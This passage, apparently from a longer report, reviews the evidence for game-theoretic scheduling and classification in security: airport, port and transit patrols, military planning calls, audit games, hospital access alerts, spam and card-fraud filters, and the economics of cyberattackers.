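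### Air marshals and port patrols

IRIS assigns federal air marshals to the international flights of US airlines. Each flight has its own payoffs for the defender and the attacker. Even ten marshals and 100 flights allow about 17 trillion possible assignments, so the solver works with the probability of covering each flight instead of listing every assignment. Very little is public about how well IRIS performs. *Security Applications* (2009), an article by developers of these systems, explains that ideal controlled experiments are often impossible once an agency is using such a program, and that laboratory experiments leave out features of the real problem.

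The Coast Guard began scheduling boat patrols in Boston with the PROTECT program in April 2011. The program chooses when a patrol starts, which parts of the port it visits and how thoroughly the crew inspects each one. An, Shieh and colleagues first tried routing boats from one target to the next, but crews felt micromanaged (*PROTECT*, 2012). Grouping nearby targets into nine patrol areas gave the crews more freedom. Dog handlers at the airport had also preferred a looser schedule.

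A firm of risk analysts assigned a value to each target based on likely deaths, injuries and economic damage. An and colleagues treated the game as zero-sum for simplicity. They also combined patrols that visit the same areas and do the same work in a different order, since these have the same payoff. For patrols of up to 90 minutes, this reduced the memory needed from 540 to 20 megabytes. They compare the method to the abstraction used in large sequential games.

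PROTECT was the first deployed system to use the quantal response model, in which the attacker usually but not always picks the better target. Its algorithm, PASAQ, needs a value for λ, the attacker's precision. Coast Guard experts could suggest only a broad range, and An and colleagues settled on 0.5 to 4. An attacker with a λ of 0.5 is 1.6 times as likely to choose a target that is worth one point more to him, and with a λ of 4 he is 55 times as likely. They used 1.5 because it gave the best average result across the range.

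In simulations, this strategy did better throughout that range than one designed for a perfectly rational attacker. However, the simulated attackers all followed the quantal response model, which often predicted people's choices badly in the later laboratory experiments.

An and colleagues also published patrol records from before and after the change. Before PROTECT, crews made many visits on one day of the week and few on another, and on some days they visited less valuable areas more often than more valuable ones. With PROTECT, the quiet day disappeared and the more valuable areas consistently got more visits. This is good evidence that the patrols became less predictable, but part of the new pattern may come from the Coast Guard's new map, which merged the old areas into fewer, larger ones.

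A Coast Guard team that played the part of terrorists judged that patrols deterred attacks better than they had before PROTECT. Crews, who had filed no documented reports of illicit activity before PROTECT, began to file some, with no more boats than before. But the same team had also given the crews better guidance on how to patrol, so it was in effect evaluating its own work, and nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the schedule and how much from the guidance.

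Coast Guard staff also needed help to trust random schedules. One user complained that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in a 60-day test. With 60 patrols and 24 equally likely starting hours, about two of the hours should go unused by chance. A supervisor who scheduled patrols to fill such gaps would make the next patrol easier to predict.

### Fare inspectors on the Los Angeles Metro

The Los Angeles Metro provided the best field test, because fare evasion happens every day and its cost is known in dollars. Most stations had no gates, and a 2007 estimate put the loss at $5.6 million. The first version of the scheduling program, TRUSTS, gave officers a timed list of trains to ride and stations to check. In four of five trials, officers missed their next train because they had stopped to write a citation or deal with an emergency, and the rest of the list often became useless.

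Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues (2014), in *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, replaced a fixed schedule with a plan that covers every station and minute. An officer who falls behind enters the delay on a smartphone, which looks up the current place and time in the plan and draws a new schedule from that point. A linear program computes the plan by solving a zero-sum game with payoffs based on the $1.50 fare, the fine and the number of riders. Lisý and colleagues later used the poker algorithm CFR+ on a similar problem with artificial timetables, so it could probably produce such plans too.

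In simulations with six patrol teams, a 5% chance of delay raised fare evasion from 11% to 74% if officers abandoned the old list after an interruption. With the new plan, evasion hardly changed. The jump is probably so large because an efficient schedule gives many riders just enough reason to pay, so a slight drop in inspections makes evasion worthwhile for all of them at once. Real riders do not calculate so precisely, and their response would probably be more gradual.

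The field trial took place on 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. Two officers patrolled the 22-station Blue Line for up to two hours a day. They followed the game-theoretic plan on 11 days and a plan that chose each move with equal probability on the other ten. Nobody told them which plan they were following. With either plan, they could request a new schedule starting from a better location if they thought the current one was a waste of time. They did this on eight of the ten equal-probability days and never on the game-theoretic days.

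| Average per 30 minutes | Game-theoretic plan | Random plan |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.8 | 60.9 |
| Warnings, citations and arrests | 15.5 | 9.6 |
| Captures per 100 passengers checked | 16.0 | 15.7 |

Delle Fave and colleagues found that the game-theoretic plan led to 63% more captures than the random one, a statistically significant difference. But the officers also checked 59% more passengers, and the proportion without a valid ticket was almost the same. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from sending officers where there were more people. Unlike the random plan, the game-theoretic plan took account of passenger numbers.

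Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge that a simple rule such as "go to the busiest stations" might have done as well in such a short trial, and say they had no time to test one. They expect such a rule to fail eventually because riders would learn where the inspectors are, which is plausible, but the trial provides no evidence for it. The officers patrolled too little for riders to learn the odds of inspection, so they describe the trial as a test of a maximin strategy rather than of a strategy that riders had observed.

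Captures are also an awkward measure of success, because there would be none if the schedule persuaded everyone to buy a ticket. A longer trial would need to measure the share of riders without tickets, preferably by having separate inspectors check riders at random.

The statistical test treated about 54 half-hours as independent observations, but half-hours on the same day shared the same officers and weather, so the effective number may be closer to 21. The random plan also always ran on the day after the game-theoretic one. The difference between the plans is large enough that it may well remain after accounting for these problems, but a second trial would be more useful than a better analysis of the first.

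### A comparison with human schedulers

Schedules made by experienced staff are a harder test for a program that has passenger statistics than random schedules are, because the staff have similar knowledge. *Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) describes a comparison with such schedules during a counter-terrorism exercise on the Los Angeles Metro. Eighty officers in 23 teams protected ten stations, following schedules made by people for the first three hours and by the program for another three. Every half-hour, observers at each station rated their agreement with 12 statements about security there.

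The program's schedules scored higher on 11 of the 12 statements. The other statement was about whether the schedule had kept officers from finishing what they were doing, which the observers could not judge well because they had not seen the schedules.

The officers always used the human schedules first, so they had three hours of practice and a debriefing before they tried the program's. Reversing the order at half of the stations would easily have dealt with this problem. The ratings measure how secure the stations seemed, and no mock attacker tried to get past the patrols.

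The same project included a two-day test of patrols against ordinary crime, in which officers wrote five citations and made two arrests. The test had no comparison group, so it shows only that officers could follow the schedules.

### Measuring attacks that do not happen

When a patrol stops an attacker at the planning stage, there is no record of it. Taylor and colleagues point out that measuring deterrence requires knowing how many attacks would have happened without it. An agency could switch the system on and off and compare the results, but they consider this impractical at best and unethical at worst.

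A period without attacks is weak evidence that a patrol schedule works, because attacks are rare anyway. Suppose an airport can expect one attack every 20 years. The chance of five years without an attack is then about 78%, or 88% if a new schedule halves the risk. For someone who first thought the schedule was equally likely to halve the risk or do nothing, five years without an attack should raise the chance that it works from 50% to only 53%.

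Other figures can be interpreted in opposite ways. Boston's increase in reports of illicit activity could mean that crews noticed more of it, or that more people were willing to try it. Attackers may also choose another target. Taylor and colleagues count this as a success for an airport's own system, which is reasonable from the airport's point of view, but the public gains little if the attack takes place at a railway station instead.

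The developers say that no single test can settle the matter, so agencies should combine as many kinds of test as possible. For ARMOR, Taylor and colleagues cite calculations within the model, laboratory games, arrests, and the opinions of police and outside experts. ARMOR's schedules did better than equal probabilities in every version of the laboratory game with pirates, although in one version a maximin strategy would have done better than ARMOR. A senior airport police officer told Congress that the airport had become safer, partly because of ARMOR, and a team of Israeli transport security experts called it a key part of the airport's defences.

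This approach is sound if the tests can go wrong in different ways. Suppose the odds that a system is good start out even, and a good system is twice as likely as a useless one to pass each of two tests. Passing both raises the odds to four to one if the tests' errors are independent, but only to two to one if both tests rely on the same mistaken payoffs.

For ARMOR, the laboratory games and the outside review are at least partly independent of the calculations. The police's opinions are less independent, because the police helped build the model and had publicly committed to it. Together, these tests are good evidence that the schedules improved on a fixed rota. They are much weaker evidence that a game-theoretic schedule is better than a simple weighted lottery that favours valuable targets, because few of them included such a lottery. Taylor and colleagues also note that none of the evaluations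 measured ARMOR's costs or any extra delay for travellers.

It is unclear how many of these systems are still running. The U.S. Coast Guard said that Boston was still using PROTECT and that further tests were under way in New York and Los Angeles, but an archived copy of the statement dates from October 2012. The U.S. Army wrote in July 2019 that the Transportation Security Administration, the Coast Guard and the Los Angeles Metro were using such research. It said that the schedules reduced costs and the chance of attack, but gave no figures. No official audit of ARMOR, IRIS, PROTECT or TRUSTS appears to be public, so almost all the evidence comes from the people who built the systems and the agencies that adopted them.

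### Strategy Robot and the US Army

Sandholm has two companies. According to Facebook AI, Strategic Machine applies his laboratory's technology to poker, gaming, business and medicine, while Strategy Robot handles defence and intelligence. Pluribus contained large parts of the code the companies license. It also contained code written with Facebook specifically for poker, which the partners agreed not to use for defence work.

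Sandholm founded Strategy Robot in early 2018. Simonite (2019) reported in *A Poker-Playing Robot Goes to Work for the Pentagon* that in August 2018 the company received a two-year US Army contract worth up to $10 million. The contract supported the Defense Innovation Unit, which the Pentagon created to speed the military's adoption of commercial technology. The company was to adapt its technology for war games and for simulations that explore military strategy.

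The contract shows that the Army was interested enough to pay for development, but not that the software worked. Neither Simonite's report nor the Army's 2019 statement gives any test results. The $10 million was a maximum, so the Army may have spent less. According to the Army, it and the National Science Foundation funded the mathematical modelling in the Pluribus project, while Facebook funded the poker.

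Five years after the contract, Sandholm described a wide gap between theory and practice. In 2023 the Defense Department gave him a Vannevar Bush fellowship to work on game theory that scales to large problems. Carnegie Mellon University's *DOD Selects Sandholm for Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellows* values the fellowship at $3 million over five years. The abstract of his project stated that game theory had mainly served small, stylized models. Research proposals naturally stress what remains to be done, but Sandholm is the person best placed to know, and his account is more modest than the 2017 claim that the Libratus techniques were largely independent of their domain.

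### The Pentagon's 2026 call

In May 2026, the Pentagon asked small companies for military planning software that closely resembles a poker program. The call, *Game-Theoretic AI for Robust Course of Action (COA) Generation and Wargaming*, sought an engine that would compute approximate Nash equilibria in large zero-sum games with imperfect information and learn both sides' strategies through self-play in detailed simulations. Govly's *SBIR Solicitation* lists the Strategic Capabilities Office as the buyer.

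According to the requirements reproduced by G2Xchange, the engine must beat plans made by human experts, and the most important test is whether it can defeat experienced opposing teams. It must scale from a fight between individual aircraft to operations with thousands of assets. It should run on ordinary processors and give a usable strategy whenever the user stops it.

Several of these conditions suit the poker algorithms well. According to Facebook AI, Pluribus trained without graphics processors and cost less than $150 at typical cloud prices. CFR's average strategy is available after any round, and its worst-case guarantee improves with more rounds.

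Other conditions are harder to meet. Under the call, the engine should need no prior assumptions about the enemy's tactics. Self-play removes the need to guess which tactics the enemy will choose, but the simulator still has to include every tactic the enemy could choose. Two countries at war also rarely want exactly opposite things, since both usually prefer to avoid an escalation that would ruin them. An engine that treats every enemy loss as an equal gain could recommend a dangerous plan.

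Commanders must also be able to understand the plans, so under the call they should be built from standard pieces of military doctrine rather than produced by one large neural network. This is a form of abstraction, and its usual weakness is that an enemy who acts outside the doctrine may find moves for which the plan has no good reply.

Playing against human teams is a useful test of an engine, but it is hard to repeat often enough because a serious war game can take days. Libratus played 120,000 hands because luck decides short matches. An engine no better than its opponents would win at least eight games out of ten about one time in 18. Even a long series of wins would not measure how much an opponent could gain by studying patterns in the engine's play. The Pentagon could learn more by giving one team the software for several weeks and rewarding its members for every weakness they found.

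The call opened on May 27 and closed on June 24, according to Sweetspot's *Game-Theoretic AI for Robust Course of Action (COA) Generation and Wargaming* (2026). Applicants had to already have a mature prototype and measurements of its performance against expert teams. The Pentagon evidently thought some company might have both. The call itself contains no such measurements, and any that exist would be in the applications. Published results for the poker technology still come mainly from poker and other games, not military planning.

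A second call, open from July 22 to August 19, asked for a prototype that could coordinate at least 200 drones under electronic interference and in bad weather, using courses of action optimised with game theory. Sweetspot also lists a requirement to turn the commander's intent into a formal utility function. The poker programs never had to do this because chips already measure the value of each outcome. With drones, an officer would have to state before the mission how many it is worth losing to find a ship an hour sooner.

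## Fraud, audits and alert triage: tests on real records

Terrorist attacks are too rare to show whether a patrol schedule works, but fraud happens every day and leaves records. By 2019, when Facebook AI named fraud prevention as a possible use of its poker techniques, researchers had spent 15 years applying game theory to spam, false claims and the misuse of private data. Many of them used real records, but in nearly every case they had to assume how a cheat would respond to the new defence, because the records only showed how people had behaved under the old one.

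### How fraud differs from a poker hand

A poker player knows that everyone at the table is trying to win his money, whereas a bank deals with millions of customers who are nearly all honest. Mead, Lewris and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments*, studied nearly 86 million card transactions from a major financial institution, of which only about one in 1,000 was fraudulent. The fraudsters are also anonymous, and one who loses a stolen card can return with another.

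Banks can't check every transaction by hand, so they rely on a *classifier*, a program that uses details such as the amount and the merchant to estimate how likely a transaction is to be fraudulent. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of fraudulent transactions and 1% of honest ones. Out of a million transactions, 1,000 of them fraudulent, it flags 900 fraudulent transactions and 9,990 honest ones, so about eleven out of twelve flagged transactions are honest.

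False alarms cost money too. If a missed fraud costs the bank $200 and turning away an honest customer costs it $10 in lost business, the bank should decline a transaction when

200*p* > 10(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability of fraud. This means declining anything above about 4.8%. A fraudster who knows the rule will try to make his purchases look like ones that score lower. The game is general-sum, because the $10 lost on an honest customer does not go to the fraudster.

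### How many audits remove the incentive to cheat

Auditing is the simplest case, because an audit reveals the truth and no classifier is needed. Suppose a false expense claim gains an employee $100 if nobody checks it and leaves him $900 worse off if somebody does. If the company audits each claim with probability *p*, he can expect to gain

100(1 − *p*) − 900*p* = 100 − 1,000*p*

At *p* = 10% this is zero, and at any higher rate he does better to be honest.

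The company has to commit to that rate. If each audit costs $20 and nobody cheats, the auditors find nothing and a manager will want to cancel the audits. Without a commitment, the company is willing to audit only if at least a fifth of claims are false, since an audit saves $100 when it uncovers a false one. In the Nash equilibrium, a fifth of claims are therefore false and the company loses $20 per claim on average. If it commits to auditing slightly more than 10% of claims, no rational employee cheats and the audits cost about $2 per claim.

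Now suppose the company receives 900 small claims and 100 large ones a month. Cheating gains $100 on a small claim and $600 on a large one, and the penalty is still $900. To deter every false claim, the company would have to audit 10% of the small claims and 40% of the large ones, 130 in all, but it can afford only 65.

| Use of 65 audits | Gain from a small false claim | Gain from a large false claim | Company's loss if he picks the better one |
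|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for every claim | $35 | $503 | $561 |
| Large claims only | $100 | −$375 | $100 |
| 29.5 small, 35.5 large (on average) | $67 | $67 | $97 or $387 |
| 29 small, 36 large | $68 | $60 | $97 |

The third plan leaves the employee the smallest gain, but it also leaves him indifferent between large and small claims, and a large one costs the company four times as much. Shifting half an audit to the large claims makes him prefer the small ones. Auditing only large claims does almost as well, so most of the benefit comes from covering those first.

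A company can also raise the penalty. At $1,900, auditing 5% of the $100 claims would be enough. Harsh penalties have costs of their own, however, and Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, give the example of a hospital whose staff work less well in fear of heavy fines. They extended the security game so that the auditor chooses a punishment level *x* as well as the audit probabilities. If the auditor checks the target of the violation with probability *p*, the violator's payoff is

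*p*(*U*ᵃ − *x*) + (1 − *p*)*U*ᵘ

where *U*ᵃ and *U*ᵘ are his payoffs with and without an audit, before punishment. The auditor pays a cost proportional to *x* whether or not she catches anyone. In the expenses example, suppose each dollar of penalty costs the company $1 in lost work for every 1,000 small claims. Penalties of $900 and $1,900 then both lead to a total cost of $2,900, including the audits. The best penalty is about $1,300, with a 7% audit rate and a total cost of about $2,730.

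Multiplying *p* by *x* makes the problem harder than an ordinary security game, which linear programming can solve. Blocki and colleagues showed that, apart from special cases, the best plan either never audits a given target or makes it exactly as attractive to the violator as the one the violator chooses. This let them write an algorithm that runs in a reasonable time and gets as close to the best plan as the auditor wants. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several auditors who can each check only some kinds of violation, and to different punishments for different targets.

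*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives efficient audit policies that assume a cheat who is indifferent between options will choose the one that is worst for the auditor. It leaves open what to do when an audit can miss a violation. If audits in the expenses example detected only half of the false claims they examined, the company would have to audit 20% of claims instead of 10%.

### Snooping in hospital records

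Hospital staff need quick access to patients' records, so most hospitals let them open almost any record and look for abuses afterwards. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center open records about 1.8 million times on a workday, which triggers more than 30,000 alerts. An alert may mean, for example, that an employee has opened the record of a neighbour, a colleague or somebody with the same surname. Nearly all of the alerts have an innocent explanation.

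If privacy officers always started with the most serious type of alert, an employee could safely commit a less serious violation whose alert they never had time to check. In Yan and colleagues' model, the auditor therefore chooses the order of alert types at random and limits the time spent on each. Seven types can be ordered in 5,040 ways, too many to consider at once for every set of limits. The algorithm starts with a few orders and adds others that improve the plan, much as double oracle adds strategies.

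Yan and colleagues took the frequency of each alert type from 28 workdays of Vanderbilt logs and simulated 50 employees, each able to snoop on any of 50 patients. Their audit plan did better than random orders, random time limits and a fixed order that put the most damaging violations first. The fixed order generally did very badly because the simulated employees could predict it. With 90 audits a day, just over a fifth of the average daily number of alerts, the plan deterred all 50 employees.

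Yan and colleagues used real logs but simulated the snooping. They chose the payoffs themselves and assumed that every employee knew the full audit plan and would snoop if they stood to gain. They concede that they do not know how sensitive the result is to the payoffs. Their second test used 1,000 real credit applications, but they invented the rules that turned these into fraud alerts and again assumed how applicants would cheat. Both tests show that predictable audits are dangerous against calculating opponents, but they do not measure how many employees or applicants calculate in this way.

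### Warning people that an audit may follow

A hospital can also show a warning before it opens a record. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that immediately decides whether to display a message such as "Your access may be investigated. Would you like to proceed?" and chooses which accesses to audit at the end of the day. The hospital therefore shows the warning before it has chosen what to audit, whereas the company in the insider-attack game with false warnings already knew which computers it was monitoring.

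One of the alert types in the study shows how this works. An employee who opens the record of somebody with the same surname gains 400 if nobody audits him and loses 2,000 if somebody does. The hospital gains 100 by catching him and loses 400 by missing him. If it can audit only 10% of these accesses, he expects

0.9 × 400 − 0.1 × 2,000 = 160

so he goes ahead, and the hospital loses 350 on average.

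Suppose the hospital instead shows a warning on 60% of these accesses and spends all its audits on those. The chance of an audit after a warning is then 10/60, or one in six, which is just enough to make the employee's expected gain zero. If he withdraws when warned, he succeeds only on the 40% of accesses without a warning, and the hospital's average loss falls to 160. As in the earlier signalling game, this assumes he breaks ties in the hospital's favour.

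An employee could try to get around the warnings by withdrawing each request that triggered one and asking again until none appeared. Yan and colleagues therefore set aside 1% or 5% of the audit budget to examine repeated requests.

The test covered 10.75 million accesses over 56 working days in 2017. For each of 15 test days, the system used the previous 41 days to predict how many alerts were still to come. With the smaller reserve and the lowest penalty for deterring honest staff, warnings improved the hospital's expected result by 16% with a budget of 30 audits a day and by 77% with a budget of 70. Updating the audit probabilities during the day without showing warnings made little difference.

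The logs contain one piece of real evidence about how people respond to warnings. Vanderbilt already showed warnings, though it had not optimised them, and users withdrew after 18.6% of them. Most of those users were presumably honest, so the figure measures the inconvenience of warnings better than it measures deterrence. Yan and colleagues assumed that a snooper would respond exactly as the theory predicts, but in the laboratory version of the insider-attack game, people ignored warnings far more often than predicted.

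The benefit also depends on how common snooping is, since the model assumes one attacker every day. There were about 197 same-surname alerts a day, and warning on 60% of them would make about 22 honest users withdraw. In the study's most favourable setting, each withdrawal counts as a loss of 1. The warnings save 190 per attack, so they are worth showing only if somebody snoops in this way at least once every eight or nine days. In the least favourable setting, each withdrawal counts as a loss of 10, and even one snooper a day would not justify this many warnings. The harm to a patient could easily be greater than 10 if a doctor gives up on a record she needs.

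### Which security alerts to investigate

Security analysts have the same problem of too many alerts and too little time. During the 2013 attack on the retailer Target, the company's systems raised alarms, but staff missed them among the others. US Air Force networks generate millions of alerts a day, and automatic screening still leaves thousands for people to investigate. After consulting Air Force experts, Schlenker, Xu and colleagues modelled how to assign alerts to analysts in *Don’t Bury your Head in Warnings* (2017).

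In this zero-sum game, the attacker chooses a system and a method of attack. Each method triggers alerts of different severity with known probabilities. One method might raise a high-priority alert 80% of the time, a medium one 15% and a low one 5%. The defender decides how many alerts of each kind to give each analyst, and analysts may be faster or more skilled with some kinds than others.

An analyst who needs 40% of a shift for each alert can finish at most two per shift, so a plan that fills her time by giving her 2.5 on average is impossible to carry out. Schlenker and colleagues proved that finding the best workable plan is computationally hard. Their shortcut lost less than 1% compared with a full search in small games and solved games with 100 systems and ten analysts in about 40 seconds.

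With four alert types, their method gave the defender an average payoff of −7.52 across 30 randomly generated games. Investigating the most serious alerts on the most important systems first gave −9.09, and random assignment gave −9.65. Their method's loss was 17% smaller than that of the priority rule, but the games used no real alerts and assumed that the attacker knew the defender's probabilities and always chose his best option. The Air Force could learn more by hiding simulated attacks among its real alerts and comparing how many its analysts found under each plan.

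### Filters that expect spammers to respond

Audit and triage methods start from a given set of alerts, but a defender can also change the classifier that produces them. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues studied this using spam in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). They started with *naive Bayes*, a common type of filter that adds up the evidence from each word. If "free" adds 4 points, "offer" adds 2 and the filter blocks any score above zero, a message with both words scores 6 and is blocked. A spammer who finds that "seminar" and "syntax" each subtract 3 can add both to bring the score down to zero and get through. He will do so as long as he gains more from delivery than he loses by making the changes.

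The improved filter works out which disguise the spammer would choose for each message. When it receives an innocent-looking message *x*′, it estimates how often spam would look like this by adding up the probabilities of all the spam messages that would end up in this form:

*P*′(*x*′ | spam) = Σ *P*(*x* | spam)

where the sum runs over every original message *x* that the spammer would turn into *x*′, including *x*′ itself if he would leave it unchanged.

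Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. These are the results when blocking a legitimate message counts as ten times worse than letting spam through:

| What the spammer does | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the improved filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Adds up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
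| Replaces up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Synonyms still got more spam past the improved filter, but against added words it did as well as the ordinary filter did against undisguised spam. It did so well partly because the simulated spammer behaved exactly as its design assumed. He knew every detail of the ordinary filter and did not realise that the defender had replaced it. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied attackers who have to work out how a filter behaves.

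When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Words the spammer added soon looked suspicious to the filter, so he dropped them. They then looked innocent again, and he went back to using them.

Dalvi and colleagues considered computing a Nash equilibrium but thought it generally impractical. A filter that checks only whether each of ten words is present can distinguish 1,024 kinds of message. It can block or accept each kind, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible filters, a number with 309 digits. They also objected that an equilibrium gives no guidance when the opponent plays badly. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy still limits the loss against such an opponent, but their game was not zero-sum.

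*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) came closer to testing against real adaptation. In its game, the filter's designer commits to a set of weights for the words, and the senders then change their messages to lower their scores. The game penalizes senders more for larger changes. The designer looks for the weights that will work best after those changes.

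The researchers used four collections of between 75,000 and 170,000 emails, sorted by date. They trained each filter on 400 messages drawn from the oldest 4,000 and tested it on all the later ones, which spanned several years in three of the collections. The later spam came from real spammers who had since changed their methods.

The best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than standard logistic regression in 57 comparisons and significantly worse in five. It was almost level with a filter based on a Nash equilibrium, with 16 wins and 14 losses. It won 48 comparisons and lost nine against a version that assumed the senders wanted to do as much harm as possible, so treating spam as a zero-sum game made the filter too cautious. Most filters performed about equally well on the fourth collection, which covered only about three months, as expected if spammers had little time to change.

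This is good evidence that planning for spammers' responses can keep a filter useful for longer. But the spammers were reacting to the filters in use at the time, not to Brückner and Scheffer's, so the test could not measure how quickly they would have found its weaknesses. The advantage also shrank as the filters received more training data. An email provider with millions of recent messages might gain as much by retraining an ordinary filter every day.

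### Card fraud

Researchers later applied the same idea to payment cards. The University of Virginia School of Data Science describes a project in which Frankie Zeager, Aksheetha Sridhar and Nathan Fogal worked out which strategy would get the most fraudulent transactions past a classifier, then retrained the classifier to counter it. Mead and colleagues, who continued this work, report that the retrained classifiers did better than one that was never retrained. The transactions were real, but the team assumed fraudsters would adopt the strategy it had identified.

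Mead and colleagues instead let a simulated fraudster learn by trial and error. He pays $50 for a stolen card and can then attempt up to five purchases, each either small (worth $5 to him) or large (worth $50). The bank closes the card at the first purchase its classifier rejects. Across 200 stolen cards, the fraudster learns which sequence of purchases earns the most.

When the bank kept the same threshold for declining purchases, the fraudster soon found the best sequence. He captured a smaller share of the available money when the bank changed the threshold at random every 64 cards, and less still when it did so every 32 or 16 cards. Even more frequent changes brought little extra benefit.

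A bank should be careful about copying this. Mead and colleagues measured the share of the possible takings that the fraudster captured at each threshold, not the total he stole or the number of honest customers the bank turned away. A lenient threshold raises the possible takings, so a fraudster who captures a smaller share could still steal more than he would under a strict, fixed threshold. Their classifier also used only three facts about each card and scored a fraudulent purchase above an honest one only 64% of the time. Real fraudsters may share what they learn, and each would then need fewer cards to keep up with the changes.

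Other work on card fraud also relies on attacks that researchers devised. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, built a fraud game from a public set of real transactions and tested it by simulation. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) trained fraud models against artificial attacks in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, a paper hosted by the fraud-detection company Feedzai. The training reduced performance by less than 7% when nobody was attacking. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) reports that attacks designed against one type of card-fraud model also work against others, so keeping a model secret may give a bank less protection than it expects.

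### Poker algorithms and fraud

None of these studies reports a production fraud system that uses CFR or any other poker algorithm. Banks and payment companies have good reason to keep their methods secret, so this is only weak evidence about what they use. Still, the problems researchers have chosen give little reason to use CFR. The audit and triage games have only one or two stages, and linear programming can do most of the computation. In spam and card fraud, the hard part is distinguishing honest from dishonest behaviour across hundreds or thousands of details. A poker program never has to do this, because the rules define which hands are possible.

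CFR would be more useful for fraud that unfolds in steps, such as opening an account, building up a good record and then borrowing as much as possible. The payment-card game that Mead and colleagues designed unfolds this way. The fraudster can reach only 15 combinations of past purchases and has two options at each, so the bank must decide whether to accept or decline in 30 situations. The bank cannot tell whether an honest customer or a thief is holding the card, much as a poker player cannot see the other hand. If chance decides who holds the card and honest customers buy at the rates in the bank's records, CFR could solve this game in moments. It would also compute how often the bank should decline each kind of purchase, whereas Mead and colleagues drew thresholds at random from a range.

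The solution would need a field test. A bank could randomly assign new accounts to either its usual rules or the calculated probabilities, then compare fraud losses and complaints from honest customers over several months. Fraudsters would have time to notice the difference, and some might move to the accounts under the usual rules. That would make the new system look better than it would be if every account used it, so the bank would also need to check whether losses rose in the comparison group.

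## What records of real attacks show about attackers' choices

In a security game, the attacker studies the defence and chooses the target that benefits him most. Volunteers in laboratory games did this only roughly, and fraud records mostly show how fraudsters behaved under the old rules. Better evidence comes from logs of attacks on more than a million computers and from park rangers' notes on the snares they find. Both record the choices of people who risked their own time, money or freedom.

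### Why attackers ignore most weak targets

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that most internet users ignore most security precautions and still escape regular harm. If every user faced the kind of attacker the models assume, anyone with a weak password would soon lose money. There are also too few criminals to study each user closely. If there were two million criminals and two billion users, each criminal would have a thousand users to study.

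Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explains this by the attacker's costs. A criminal who wants money has to earn more than he spends across all his attacks, including the failures. Suppose one person in 1,000 uses the dog's name as the password to an account from which a thief could take $500. If finding out a dog's name takes $2 worth of work, the thief takes in an average of 50 cents per person, for a net loss of $1.50. Because the other 999 people chose better passwords, the thief doesn't attempt the attack, and the person with the bad password is safe.

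The thief could still profit if he knew whom to research. Let *d* be the share of people who are worth attacking and *T* the share of attacks that must succeed for him to break even. When *d* is small, any clue he uses to pick victims has to satisfy

P(clue | worth attacking) / P(clue | not worth attacking) ≥ *T*/*d*

If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attack in 20 has to succeed, the clue an attacker uses to choose targets must be 500 times as common among good targets as among everyone else. Herley notes that a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with cancer as among those without it. A thief who chose victims with a test that accurate would find one worthwhile victim in about 690 attempts.

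According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an attacker who works on victims one at a time needs unusually valuable ones, so he ignores almost everybody else. Mass emails avoid this problem because sending a million costs little more than sending a thousand, but defenders and competitors soon notice them. Stolen access is also hard to turn into money, because banks reverse fraudulent transfers and an accomplice who passes the money on is useful only once or twice.

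Herley supports this economic argument with scattered figures but did not test it on attack records. The argument does reveal an unstated assumption in most security games, that the attacker knows what each target is worth, as he does in the two-target example. A mass attacker doesn't know a target's value or how well its owner guards it until he has spent resources finding out.

### Attackers who keep their old tools

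A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that an intruder could use, and an *exploit* is a working method of using it. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, argue that attackers avoid writing new exploits while the old ones are still profitable. Suppose an exploit costs $50,000 to develop and each extra machine it opens is worth $1. If the old exploit still works on 80,000 of 100,000 machines, a new one that works on all of them opens only 20,000 more, and the attacker loses $30,000. Developing a new exploit becomes worthwhile once patches have closed more than half of the machines to the old one. A second exploit for the same version of a program adds almost nothing, because the first already opens those machines.

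They tested these predictions on data from the security company Symantec, which had followed more than a million computers for up to three years. The final dataset has 2.3 million records, each describing a pair of attacks on similar machines and the time between them. For about 800 days after an attack, the next one was more likely to use the same vulnerability than a new one. Among pairs of attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier study using the same Symantec platform, found that an exploit lasts about two years before another replaces it.

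Attackers also rarely used two vulnerabilities in the same software version. The main exception, in Internet Explorer 7, supports the theory because the second exploit took almost no work to write. The two flaws were so similar that it was essentially a copy of the first exploit with different variable names.

Attackers appear to use only a tiny share of known vulnerabilities. Allodi and colleagues cite studies of web attacks that found about 100 in use out of the 50,000 in public databases, or 0.2%. Those studies are old, and both numbers have certainly changed since AI models began finding vulnerabilities by the hundred, so 0.2% is not a reliable estimate of today's rate.

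The evidence has other weaknesses. Symantec had collected the data by 2013, and its products record only attacks they recognise, which favours old exploits over new ones. The statistical model explains only about 10% of the variation in the number of machines attacked. The records do not identify individual attackers, so the delays might be due to a shortage of people who can write exploits or to inefficient trade in them. Allodi and colleagues think a shortage is unlikely because many sellers compete in the underground markets.

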